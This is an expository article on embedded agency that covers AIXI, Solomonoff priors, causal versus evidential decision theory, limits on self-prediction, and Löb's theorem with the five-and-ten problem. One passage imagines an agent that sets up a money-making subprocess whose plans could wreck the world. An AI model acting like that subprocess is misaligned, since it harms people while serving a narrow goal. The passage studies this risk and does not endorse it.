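# Embedded agency: reasoning and choice by an agent that is part of its own world

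## The agent of standard decision theory and the agent inside its world

Embedded agency is the study of how an agent should reason and choose when it is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, usually describes an agent that stands outside its world, learns about it through one fixed channel, acts on it through another, and never has to think about its own workings. This description fits a chess program better than it fits a robot or a person, because robots and people are part of the environment they make decisions about, and other things in that environment can predict, copy, damage or rebuild them.

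Leike's doctoral thesis on ideal learning agents, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls the picture of an agent separate from its environment the "dualistic model". Leike accepts this model for chess, Go and video games, but he thinks it is often false for agents in the real world, and he describes the theory of decision for those agents as "still underdeveloped". *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the same distinction with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He watches a screen, presses buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy's game is real life, and she is inside it.

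### The idealised agent

Alexei's theory consists of a set of actions, an environment and a utility function. The environment is treated here as a function that takes an action and returns an outcome. The utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. If the agent knows the environment, it chooses by searching for the action whose outcome has the highest number. Mathematicians write this as $\arg\max_a f(a)$, the action $a$ for which the score $f(a)$ is greatest.

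Usually the agent does not know which environment it faces. It then needs a prior, meaning a probability for each environment it considers possible, and a way to change those probabilities as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule does this. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

Hypotheses that made the evidence likely gain probability and the others lose it. The agent then calculates each action's expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by the probabilities of the environments, and takes the action with the highest average. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets this out as a matrix of acts, states of the world and outcomes, and requires the states to be independent of the acts. Much of the difficulty of embedded agency comes from this seemingly minor condition.

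In a simple example of the whole procedure, an agent faces a machine with a left button, a right button and a lamp. The machine is either type A or type B, and the agent initially assigns each type a probability of one half. The left button pays 10 dollars on type A and nothing on type B, while the right button pays 6 dollars on both. The lamp shows green with probability 0.9 on type A and 0.3 on type B. The agent cares only about money.

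Before the agent looks at the lamp, the left button is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 dollars and the right button 6, so the agent would press right. It then sees that the lamp is green. The probability of green was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, of which 0.45 came from type A, so the probability of type A rises to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. The left button is now worth 7.50 dollars and the right button still 6, so the agent presses left.

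### AIXI

The fullest version of this agent is AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents it as a candidate for the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI does the same calculation as in the lamp case, but over every computable environment instead of the two machine types, and for a lifetime of actions instead of one press.

The agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle $k$, up to a last cycle $m$, the agent sends an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter models both as Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. Two shared tapes connect them, one for actions and one for percepts (observations with their rewards). Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

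In the notation that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use for it, AIXI's choice in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is a program that simulates an environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The last sum is over every program that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the percepts the agent has already received and the future percepts it is considering. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the end. To their left, sums and maxima alternate. The agent averages over the percepts the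 environment may send, since it does not control them, and maximises over its own later actions, since it expects to choose well then too. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action to take now.

The formula applies Bayes' rule implicitly. The last sum excludes any program that would have produced a different past, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The formula also omits the division by $P(e)$, because a constant factor does not change which action ranks highest.

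The weights make up the Solomonoff prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, who published the theory behind it in 1964. Equivalently, a string's prior probability is the chance that a universal machine's output begins with that string when coin flips determine its program. Coin flips produce short programs more often than long ones, so simple explanations get higher prior probability, and every computable explanation gets more than zero. Changing the universal machine changes these probabilities by at most a constant factor, though Leike points out that the constant can be large.

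What recommends such a prior is a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a hypothesis $h$ has prior weight $w(h)$. The agent's overall probability for any evidence $e$ is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, and $h$ alone contributes $w(h) \cdot h(e)$ to it. The whole cannot be smaller than the part. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log P(e) \;\le\; -\log h(e) - \log w(h).$$

If a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the agent's total loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $-\log w(h)$, no matter how much evidence it sees. In the lamp case each type had weight one half, so with logarithms to base 2 the agent's total loss can never exceed that of either type by more than one bit. The agent gave the green lamp a probability of 0.6 and type A gave it 0.9, so the agent's loss was about 0.58 bits higher.

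Leike gives a version that bounds the number of mistakes. Whenever a predictor guesses the next bit wrong, it has given the right bit a probability of one half or less, so the probability it assigns to the true sequence at least halves. That probability never falls below the prior weight of the program that generates the sequence. With the Solomonoff prior, the predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses on a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, even if the sequence is infinite.

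Hutter notes that no bound of this kind is possible for an agent that acts rather than only predicts. Leike explains that this is partly because an agent receives no evidence about what would have happened had it acted otherwise, so its errors about untried actions can persist. An environment may also contain traps, where a single wrong action does permanent harm. Leike proves that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, whereas it adds only a constant to a predictor's error bound.

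AIXI is also uncomputable, which means that no program can carry out its calculation. Hutter described it as "only asymptotically computable" and offered a bounded substitute, AIXI*tl*, which competes with all agents of program length up to $l$ and running time up to $t$ per cycle. AIXI*tl* needs time of the order $t \cdot 2^l$ per cycle. Leike later showed that exact AIXI is harder to compute than Hutter's phrase suggests. It is not even limit-computable, which means that no program produces guesses that converge to AIXI's choices, although limit-computable approximations come within any chosen margin of AIXI's value.

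AIXI is incomputable, but every environment in its sum is a program, so no hypothesis it considers could contain a copy of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this sort of reason. They add that if the agent's actions must also be predicted, the process that generates the whole history lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class.

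Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI gets its results by being far larger than the world it has to learn about, a method that an agent inside the world cannot use even approximately. They say they are not objecting that AIXI cannot run on a real computer. They accept theories that nobody could ever run, provided these explain something about agents that do run.

### Grain of truth and logical omniscience

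The discussion so far has relied on two assumptions about belief. One is that the agent's prior contains a grain of truth, which means that it gives positive probability to the process that actually generates the agent's experience. The phrase comes from game theory, and the usual term in statistics and machine learning is realizability. Leike, who assumes realizability throughout his thesis, regards it as a weak assumption as long as the class of hypotheses is large. That is reasonable for a dualistic agent whose prior includes all computable environments, but the condition fails for an agent that cannot store even one complete description of its world.

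The bound on predictive loss still holds when none of the agent's hypotheses is true, because it only compares the agent's predictions with those of each hypothesis. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's probabilities may then be badly calibrated, its estimates of simple averages may be arbitrarily far off, and its beliefs may oscillate forever.

The lamp case can show the last of these. Suppose the agent watches the lamp flash many times, but the machine is of a third type that the agent never thought of. Each green flash multiplies the odds of type A over type B by 3, and each non-green flash divides them by 7. If the true frequency of green is about 64 per cent, the two effects cancel on average, and the odds wander up and down without settling. The agent becomes nearly certain of type A, then of type B, then of type A again. Throughout, it predicts the lamp almost as well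 as the better of its two hypotheses. But it prefers the left button whenever its probability for type A is above 0.6, so its choice keeps switching, however much data it gets.

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Probability theory includes this assumption because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. A logically omniscient agent that knows the rules of chess already knows whether White can force a win. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game will respond to a given series of button presses. If a logically omniscient agent knows its own program, it knows what it will do before it has decided.

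### Causal and evidential decision theory

The textbook condition that states be independent of acts doesn't specify whether the independence is causal or evidential. An act can be evidence about a state without influencing it. The distinction doesn't matter in the lamp case, because pressing left neither changes the machine's type nor tells the agent anything about it, so the agent can use the same probabilities for both buttons. When acts do give evidence about states, decision theorists disagree about how the agent should choose. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) assigns the expected-utility theory of the statistician Leonard Savage to the dualistic case, where the agent is separate from its environment, and two rival theories, causal and evidential decision theory, to the case where the agent is inside it.

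Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by the outcomes to expect given the news that one has done it. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. Writing $u(a,s)$ for the utility of act $a$ in state $s$, and taking the states to be things the act cannot influence, the two scores are

$$\text{EDT: } \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

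The case for the second, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that a good decision should cause good outcomes, and producing only a sign of a good outcome does not cause that outcome.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. The opaque box holds 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor with an excellent record expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor makes its forecast and fixes the contents of the boxes before the agent chooses.

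Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. Taking one box is then strong evidence that the opaque box contains the million, so EDT recommends taking one. A CDT agent treats the contents as settled, so it assigns the same probability $p$ to the opaque box being full whichever act it considers. Taking both boxes then has an expected payoff exactly 1,000 dollars higher, whatever $p$ is.

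The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure without a predictor. In the ordinary dilemma, two isolated players each cooperate or defect. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, each player gets 2 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 dollars and the other gets nothing. In the twin version, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same program after the same experiences, so the two always make the same choice. In the table below, $p$ is the probability the agent assigns, before choosing, to the box being full or the twin cooperating.

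| Problem | Act | EDT, in dollars | CDT, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 99% accuracy | take one box | 990,000 | 1,000,000 × *p* |
| Newcomb, 99% accuracy | take both | 11,000 | 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000 |
| Exact twin | cooperate | 2 | 2 × *p* |
| Exact twin | defect | 1 | 2 × *p* + 1 |

These results do not require a perfect predictor or a perfect copy. With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, and cooperating if the twin's choice matches the agent's more than 75 per cent of the time.

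Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Defenders of CDT point out that leaving the transparent box behind cannot put a million dollars in the other one. Their opponents reply that nearly everyone who takes one box gets the million. That dispute matters less here than the condition that gives rise to it. The two theories differ in these cases only if something in the world tracks the agent's decision by a route other than the action itself. The predictor tracks it by modelling the agent, and the twin by running the same program. Hutter's private work tape rules this out, because the environment cannot read it. Demski and Garrabrant remark that whether an agent with a twin should count both choices as its own depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". In the dualistic picture, that boundary is given as part of the problem.

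### What the lamp case took for granted

The agent at the lamp machine had a table of payoffs with an entry for left and an entry for right, but it pressed only one button. An outside observer can make sense of the unused entry by imagining a different agent plugged into the same machine. If the agent is part of the world, however, which button it presses is a fact about that world. Suppose it can work out that it will press left. Then right has probability zero, and the probability of any payoff given right is 0/0, which is undefined. If a copy of the agent is pressing buttons elsewhere, it may also be unclear which events are the agent's output. This is what Demski and Garrabrant mean when they write that an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is then hard to say what would happen if the agent took an action that it will not take. The usual illustration is the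 five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons by proof can be led to take a five-dollar bill over a ten.

The agent also began with complete descriptions of type A and type B, one of them true, and it knew what each implied for the lamp and the buttons without having to compute it. If the agent is instead inside the machine, a complete description of the machine has to include the agent and the description it holds. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it has no room to store such a description. It therefore has to learn from hypotheses that are all false in some respect, and to act before it has worked out what they imply.

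When the agent saw the green lamp and updated from 0.5 to 0.75, it remained the same agent, following the same rule and still wanting money. The machine could not rewrite it, and neither of its two buttons let it change how it calculated. A physical agent, by contrast, can reason about itself and alter itself, or build a successor more capable than it is. It then needs grounds for trusting that a reasoner it cannot fully check will continue to serve its goals.

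At the last step, a single, indivisible agent compared 7.50 with 6. An embedded agent is made of the same sort of parts as the lamp and the wiring, and those parts carry out its calculation. Some of them may run their own searches for solutions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and, to fund this, sets up a process whose only goal is to make money. That process could propose plans that make money but wreck the world. The difficulty is keeping an agent's parts working towards the agent's goals.

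Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four contrasts as separate. An agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent may well contain copies of it, which is one way an agent can lack well-defined input and output channels.

An embedded agent, in the now-standard sense, is part of the environment it models and acts on. Older papers use other words for the idea, chiefly "physicalistic" and "naturalistic". The word "embedded" can also mislead, because Hutter introduces AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment" and means only that the agent and the environment exchange actions and percepts. Embedded agency concerns what correct reasoning and choice would be for an agent inside its own world, which makes it distinct from embodied or situated cognition, a programme in cognitive science about how bodies and surroundings shape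 the thinking of actual creatures.

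## Can an agent predict itself? Early answers, 1950 to 2008

If an agent is part of its world, a complete forecast of that world includes the agent's own next act. Philosophers, physicists and game theorists encountered this problem long before computer scientists named it. Several of them proved theorems about it using only a count of states or a device that has to contradict its own answer.

### Forecasts that reach their subject

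In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour, even under classical physics. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, counts him among the first to apply self-reference to physical systems. Part of Popper's argument is that a machine that predicts itself needs an up-to-date description of its own state, but writing the description changes the state. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it.

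Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, took up the human case in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He imagined a woman whose brain is fully deterministic and a scientist who knows its exact state. The scientist can work out what she will choose and lock the forecast in a drawer. If he shows it to her and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state he started from, so the forecast may fail. He could instead look for a forecast that will come true if she believes it, but its truth would then depend on her belief, and she would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that she is not bound to believe any forecast of her choice, although everyone else ought to believe the one in the drawer.

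Her choice could still be fully determined under this conclusion, which also does not show that a forecast can never allow for its own effect. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, finds that stronger claim in the earlier literature and rejects it, because engineers make such allowances in adaptive control. Whether a self-consistent forecast exists depends on the person who hears it, and none exists for someone determined to do the opposite of whatever she is told.

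### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) deals with the size of the world rather than with self-prediction. Taken literally, Savage's theory requires a person to choose one plan for a whole lifetime after considering every possible state of what he called the grand world. He thought this absurd. In practice, people reason about a "small world", in which each state combines many states of the grand world. A final outcome in the small world is really an act with uncertain results in the grand world. In the small world of the lamp machine, for example, 10 dollars is an outcome, although its value depends on what happens afterwards.

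Savage worked out when calculations in a small world agree with those in the grand world, but he admitted that he had no general rule for choosing a good small world. The problem is worse for an embedded agent, because checking the agreement would require a description of the grand world, which the agent has no room to store.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Savage's agent assigns probabilities to states but not to its own acts. Wolfgang Spohn, in a 1977 paper, and Isaac Levi, in several later ones, defended this omission as a principle. They argued that an agent that is still deliberating cannot assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between, or, in Levi's slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction.

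Their main argument starts from the idea that the odds at which a person would bet on an event show her probability for it. The agent at the lamp machine, having seen the green light, values the left button at 7.50 dollars and the right button at 6. Someone offers it a ticket that costs 8 dollars and pays 10 if it presses right. It should buy the ticket and press right, for a total of 8 dollars. Judged by this bet, its probability for pressing right is at least 0.8. If the ticket instead costs 80 cents and pays 1 dollar, the odds are the same, but the agent should refuse, because pressing right would bring only 6.20 dollars. Its probability now appears to be below 0.8. The agent's decision to bet depended on the size of the possible gain, so the odds don't show what it expected to do.

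James Joyce replied in 2002 that this argument relies on a poor model of how to measure belief. He held that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, in that they help bring about the act. Also in 2002, Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the betting argument and a companion argument, that an agent's probabilities for its own acts would be useless in choosing, and found that neither rules out self-prediction. Alan Hájek defended the same side in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). The replies seem right about the bets. A bet on an act changes the agent's reasons for acting, so it cannot measure what the agent expected beforehand, but this does not show that the agent expected nothing.

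The dispute matters for causal decision theory, which in Newcomb's problem requires a probability that the opaque box is full. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100 and the agent gives probability $x$ to taking one box, the natural way to calculate that probability is $0.99x + 0.01(1-x)$. Levi objected that a deliberating agent has no $x$ to put into this formula. Joyce denied that causal decision theory requires calculating the probability this way.

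### Breuer's counting argument

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or randomly. It assumes that the system includes something besides the observer, and that the observer's own state records whatever the observer has found out.

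In the simplest case, the proof works by counting states. Suppose a robot with two bits of memory is in a room that contains only the robot and a lamp, which is on or off. The robot has four possible states, but the whole room, including the robot, has eight, so the robot's memory cannot represent each state of the room distinctly. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives a general argument that also covers systems with infinitely many states. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the observer cannot tell them apart, and at least one such pair always exists.

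The word "all" matters here. If the robot's first bit reliably copies the lamp, only four of the eight room states ever occur, and the robot can tell those four apart. It cannot tell them from the other four, in which its memory is wrong about the lamp. An observer inside a system can therefore know a good deal about the whole system, as long as it assumes its own records are reliable.

*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) describes a toy physics in which a subject measures an object's position with a pointer, and the pointer's unknown momentum disturbs the result. The subject can measure that momentum with another pointer, but this second pointer's momentum is also unknown, and adding more pointers never ends the regress.

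### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert's theorems use a diagonal argument instead of a count. Szangolies illustrates the method with a table in which each row is a program that assigns yes or no to every state of a system, and each column is a state. Reversing every entry on the diagonal gives a list that disagrees with the first program about the first state, with the second program about the second state, and so on, so no program in the table produces it. Szangolies concludes that some measurements have outcomes no program can compute. That conclusion depends on his assumption that every set of states is a property somebody could measure, because an infinite list of states has more subsets than there are programs. Wolpert's version needs no assumption about computability.

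Let $U$ be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device consists of two functions on $U$. The setup $X(u)$ describes how someone has configured the device in history $u$, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Take some quantity $\Gamma(u)$, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers $\Gamma$ if for every possible value $\gamma$ there is a setup $x$, occurring in at least one history, such that

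$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,Y(u) = 1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma\,\big].$$

In words, for each question of the form "Does $\Gamma$ equal $\gamma$?" someone can set up the device so that its answer is guaranteed to be right. The definition does not refer to time, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no quantity it cannot infer, such as the device's own conclusion. To infer its conclusion, the device would have to answer "Is your conclusion no?" correctly. That requires a history $u$ in which $Y(u) = -Y(u)$, which is impossible because the conclusion $Y(u)$ is either 1 or −1.

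He also gives a version about the future of a deterministic universe. Let $H$ be the set of tomorrow's states that follow, under the laws of physics, from all of today's possible states in which a computer's display reads "yes". The computer must answer today whether tomorrow's state will lie outside $H$. If it displays "yes", tomorrow's state will lie inside $H$, and if it displays "no", tomorrow's state will lie outside, so it is wrong either way. Extra speed or memory does not help, and neither does a program that already contains the correct answer. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that sufficient knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future.

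No single device can answer every question correctly. Any device can easily give a correct answer to "Is your conclusion yes?" It fails only when its answer must report the opposite of that same answer. A second device may be able to report the opposite of the first device's answer, and Wolpert shows that every quantity can be inferred by some device.

Wolpert's next theorem is that two devices cannot infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If they could, device 1 would have a setup that guarantees $Y_1 = -Y_2$, and device 2 would have one that guarantees $Y_2 = Y_1$. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in it $Y_1 = -Y_1$, which is a contradiction.

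Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at each location, each spinning up or down. The purple device chooses a row, and its conclusion is the purple spin at the resulting location. The yellow device chooses a column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. If the two spins agree everywhere in row 1 and disagree everywhere in row 2, the purple device can infer the yellow one by using row 1 to report the yellow spin and row 2 to report its opposite. But every column then contains both an agreement and a disagreement, so no column lets the yellow device infer the purple one.

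He also defines strong inference, in which one device can force another into any chosen setup and still answer correctly about the other's conclusion. No two devices, distinguishable or not, can strongly infer each other, because strong inference is transitive and each device would then infer itself, which no device can do. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) points out that limits of this kind would hold even in a finite classical universe without chaos, and even for agents more powerful than any Turing machine.

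### Matching pennies and the grain of truth

Wolpert's pair of devices, one copying and the other reversing, has the same structure as the old game of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they differ. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
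| Player 1: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose each player is certain what the other will show and plays the best reply. If player 1's prediction is right, the coins match, and if player 2's is right, they differ, so at most one prediction can be right.

Probabilities avoid this problem, but only in one case. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will show heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $q$ and tails is worth $1-q$. Player 1 therefore shows heads for certain when $q$ is above one half, shows tails for certain when it is below, and is willing to randomise only when it is one half. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, both players toss fair coins. But a player who believes $q = 1/2$ has no reason to toss a coin, because always showing heads is worth just as much.

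In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can learn their way to such an equilibrium, under a condition on their beliefs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues set out the theorem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). The players repeat a game forever, see all past moves, and know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. Each starts with independent beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply. If the beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they do not rule out the actual course of play, then play eventually comes as close as one likes to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is because the grain of truth bounds each player's total forecasting loss relative to the truth, so its forecasts of actual play must become accurate, and best replies to accurate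 forecasts form an equilibrium.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because each player's best reply must itself be among the strategies the others consider possible. Kalai and Lehrer gave an example that meets it, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every strategy has the form "cooperate until round $t$ and then defect, but defect forever once anyone has defected", where $t$ may be infinite. A player who expects the other to defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, which is a strategy of the same form.

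The same plan fails in matching pennies. Suppose player 1's beliefs lead to a definite rule for choosing a side after each history of play. Player 2 could work out which side the rule picks each time and show the other. If player 1's beliefs allow for that strategy, player 1 will learn to predict it and start matching player 2's choices. But this is impossible, because player 2 always shows the opposite side. So either player 1's beliefs left out a strategy hardly more complicated than player 1's own, or player 1 is not playing a best reply.

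John Nachbar turned this conflict into a general theorem in 1997. It applies to repeated games in which no player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player does better by anticipating the opponent than by committing to a fixed action. In such games, no class of strategies can satisfy all four of these conditions: (1) the players learn to predict each other; (2) the class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails; (3) for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that uses only actions the randomising strategy takes with more than some minimum probability; and (4) each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

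Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) showed how fragile the equilibrium is when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. If player 1's payoff for matching on heads rises from 1 to 1.02, player 1 is indifferent when $1.02q = 1-q$, where $q$ is the probability that player 2 shows heads. This gives a $q$ of about 0.495. Player 2 would have to show heads with exactly that probability, without knowing player 1's payoff and with no reason of their own to prefer it. Foster and Young drew such small payoff changes at random from a continuous distribution and proved that, with probability one, the players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

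### Partial and probabilistic self-prediction

These theorems rule out complete self-prediction, but they allow an agent to know a lot about itself. For example, a player in Kalai and Lehrer's prisoner's dilemma can predict that it will defect, because it gains nothing in the game by proving the prediction wrong.

Even when an agent is rewarded for defying a forecast, the forecast can still be right if it is a probability. Suppose a machine reads a forecast of the chance that it will press the left button, then presses left if the forecast is below one half and right if it is above, so that no such forecast can be accurate. A forecast of exactly one half is accurate if the machine then tosses a fair coin, but if it always presses left in that case, no accurate forecast exists. Probabilities therefore help only when the agent randomises to match them, and a rational player in matching pennies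 has no motive to do so. They also don't remove every limit, since Wolpert proves impossibility results for devices that infer only with some probability.

According to Wyeth and colleagues, 22 years passed before anyone found a rich class of strategies that contains its own best replies. The solution uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. These oracles randomise their answer where a fixed one would be contradictory. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) still describe the grain of truth condition as hard to satisfy for any nontrivial class of hypotheses.

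## Choosing when one can deduce one's own choice, 2009 to 2019

The theorems rule out complete self-prediction, but in many easy cases an agent may still know its choice before making it. Evidential decision theory then has no defined value for an option the agent knows it will reject, because calculating that value means dividing 0 by 0, as in the lamp case. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent without logical omniscience can have the same problem, since it may also deduce what it will do.

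An agent can avoid the division by working with proofs instead of probabilities. It looks for a proof of what each option would yield and takes the one with the better result. It can get a definite answer about the option it rejects, but that answer may be absurd.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a program $A$ and its world as a program $U$, each of which can refer to the other's code. In outline:

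```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5,  return 5

A():  look for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
      if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5
      otherwise return 10
```

The agent chooses between a five and a ten and receives whichever it takes. It searches for a long but limited time for a proof that the five is better, and takes the ten if it finds none. Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five.

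The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns theories strong enough to describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write $\Box P$ for the statement that PA proves $P$. The theorem is then

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

In words, if the theory can prove that a proof of $P$ would guarantee the truth of $P$, then it can prove $P$. PA can therefore prove $\Box P \to P$ only for statements $P$ that it already proves, which is surprising because one might expect it to do so for every $P$. If $P$ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then $\Box P \to P$ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so the theorem implies Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

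The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $P$". If PA proves $L$, then it also proves that $L$ is provable, and together these give $P$. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves $\Box L \to \Box P$. By assumption PA also proves $\Box P \to P$, so it proves $\Box L \to P$, which is equivalent to $L$. PA therefore proves $L$, hence $\Box L$, and hence $P$.

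To apply this to the agent, let $P$ be the sentence "if $A() = 5$ then $U() = 5$, and if $A() = 10$ then $U() = 0$".

1. Suppose PA proves $P$. The agent's search then turns up a proof that the five pays more, so the agent returns 5.
2. The world pays 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of $P$ is true as well. In ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, whatever follows the "then".
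4. So if PA proves $P$, then $P$ is true. This reasoning uses only the code of $A$ and $U$, so PA can carry it out, and PA therefore proves $\Box P \to P$.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and $P$ is true. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking the ten would pay nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the ten. More thought won't help, because the agent has made no logical mistake and has no false belief to correct.

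They concede that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the five if it finds a proof and takes the ten only by default. An agent could instead search for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and take whichever bill that proof shows to pay more. It would then take the ten, because PA can very quickly prove that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer as the world gets harder to predict. If a more complicated world program produces the same payoffs, the agent finds a spurious proof before the straightforward one.

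People don't seem to have this trouble. A woman who knows she will take the ten may believe something equally absurd about taking the five, perhaps that it would mean she had gone blind, but this does no harm because she takes the ten anyway. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the ten, so it takes the five.

### Keeping the agent unsure of its act

Demski and Garrabrant find that an agent's uncertainty about what it will do often fails to solve the problem. Such uncertainty is commonly proposed as a remedy, on the grounds that no real agent can be certain its hardware works. But an agent that is 95 per cent confident it faces a five-and-ten problem can still apply the spurious reasoning to that case. Even where doubt about the hardware gives every act a positive probability, the agent may associate unusual acts with strange circumstances. Suppose an agent nearly always takes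 the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right would then mean that it was probably malfunctioning and that bad things would follow. The agent might always go left for that reason, which is unrelated to the paths themselves.

A bolder repair, the "chicken rule", makes the agent immediately take any option it proves it will not take. If PA is consistent, the agent can never find such a proof, because PA would also prove that the agent took the option, contradicting the first proof.

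The chicken rule stops the five-and-ten argument at its first step. PA can prove from the world's code that taking the ten pays 10. If it also proved $P$, which implies that taking the ten pays 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take it, and $P$ would be false. A proof of $P$ no longer guarantees that $P$ is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

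Agents that learn from experience can use a similar remedy, epsilon-exploration, which means taking each option at random with some small probability ε. If the agent plays similar games often enough, it learns how good the results of each option are. This only works if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent explore by switching to a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is the chicken rule with a threshold.

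Their counterexample is a job interview. An agent that explores in this way applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer, who can read its source code, wants someone who would not steal even with no chance of being caught. If the agent steals during random exploration, it may well benefit, because the interviewer could not have predicted the theft or may see no point in punishing a random event. If it stole habitually, it would not get the job. The agent's data are therefore accurate about what happens when it steals unpredictably, but misleading about what would happen if it were the sort of agent that steals.

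### The troll bridge

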